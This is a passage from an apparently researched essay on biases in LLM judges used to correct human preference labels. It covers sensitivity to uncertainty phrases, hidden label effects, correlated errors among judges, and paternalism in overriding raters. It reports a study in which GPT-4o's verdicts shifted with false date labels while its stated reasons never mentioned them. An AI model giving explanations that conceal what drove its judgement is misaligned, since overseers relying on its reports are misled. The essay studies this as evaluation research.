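One of those qualities is certainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing the facts, then had LLM judges mark them against a reference answer. Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers without these phrases, but only 47.8% with them. For the larger Llama 3 70B, the figure fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges went by correctness and didn't penalise doubt, perhaps because they were deciding whether an answer was right. Raters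 choosing a favourite answer sometimes do penalise it.

These models are old, and the effect shrank as they grew larger. If any of it remains, it could count against correct statistical answers.

An LLM judge's explanation may not reveal what influenced its choice. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, attached false dates to pairs of answers. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the second was labeled 1950, and 42% of the time when they swapped the labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a smaller effect. Neither model mentioned the labels in its reasons, which were always about qualities such as clarity and completeness. An LLM judge that preferred a causal story might similarly give clarity as its reason.

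Better models reduce such biases but don't remove them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that padding an answer with empty text affected a very small model's verdicts 55% of the time and those of much stronger models about 13% of the time. The benefit of adding more judges is limited because they tend to make the same errors. Among copies of the stronger models, the correlation between errors was about 0.7. By the usual formula for averaging correlated measurements, nine such judges provide as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.7), or about 1.4, independent ones. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than independent judges would have.

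Giving an AI judge the right information may help more than paying for a better model. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked three models to find errors in text, with and without the source the text was supposed to follow. They averaged the share of faulty items each model caught and the share of sound items it did not flag, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. In each case their scores differed by only about two points, even though the most expensive model cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

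A correct reference answer also helped when a question had only one right answer. For news summaries, where many answers are acceptable, a reference answer undid most of the benefit of the source. If the tired patient leaves out the base rate, a judge that sees only her message has to know it or look it up. Without the base rate, a stronger judge may just be better at assessing the prose.

LLM judges may also inherit the bias they are meant to correct. Jain and colleagues note that developers still train AI raters with human input and evaluate them against human judgements. If raters like causal stories, a developer who selects the judge that agrees with them most often will tend to select one that favours such stories too. None of the studies of LLM judges described here measured this. Any such bias may matter more in future, because *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes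 using AI to oversee systems that people can no longer supervise alone.

A developer could check whether a judge has inherited raters' preference for narrative explanations by having it compare the three sample answers. A judge suitable for correcting labels should reject the strain story each time and, unless the instructions ask for an explanation, show no strong preference between the two correct answers.

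### Overriding a stated preference

Discounting a label means deciding that a rater should have chosen differently. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it can be paternalistic to let an LLM determine the truth after people have given explicit feedback. They say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They argue that mental shortcuts may help people who have little time, but that developers should not pass them on to a model whose users may accept its answers with little question.

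The reply is persuasive for the screening example. The rater has chosen an answer for someone else, and the patient will suffer if it is wrong. Discounting the rater's label barely limits her freedom, and she might well agree with the correction if she saw the counts.

It is less persuasive when experts disagree about what counts as an error, as they do about base-rate neglect. A rater who knows the figure is right may also choose the strain story because it is kinder, or reject the statistical answer as unfair. Jain and colleagues point out that people are right by definition about their own preferences. An LLM judge that sees only the choice can't distinguish a preference from a mistake.

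When the judge flags a label, the developer could show the rater the relevant counts, have her choose again, and ask her separately which answer is correct. Leaving out the judge's verdict would put less pressure on her to agree with it. If she still prefers the strain story but now says that "about 9%" is correct, her label reflects her taste, and the developer can decide openly how much that taste should count.
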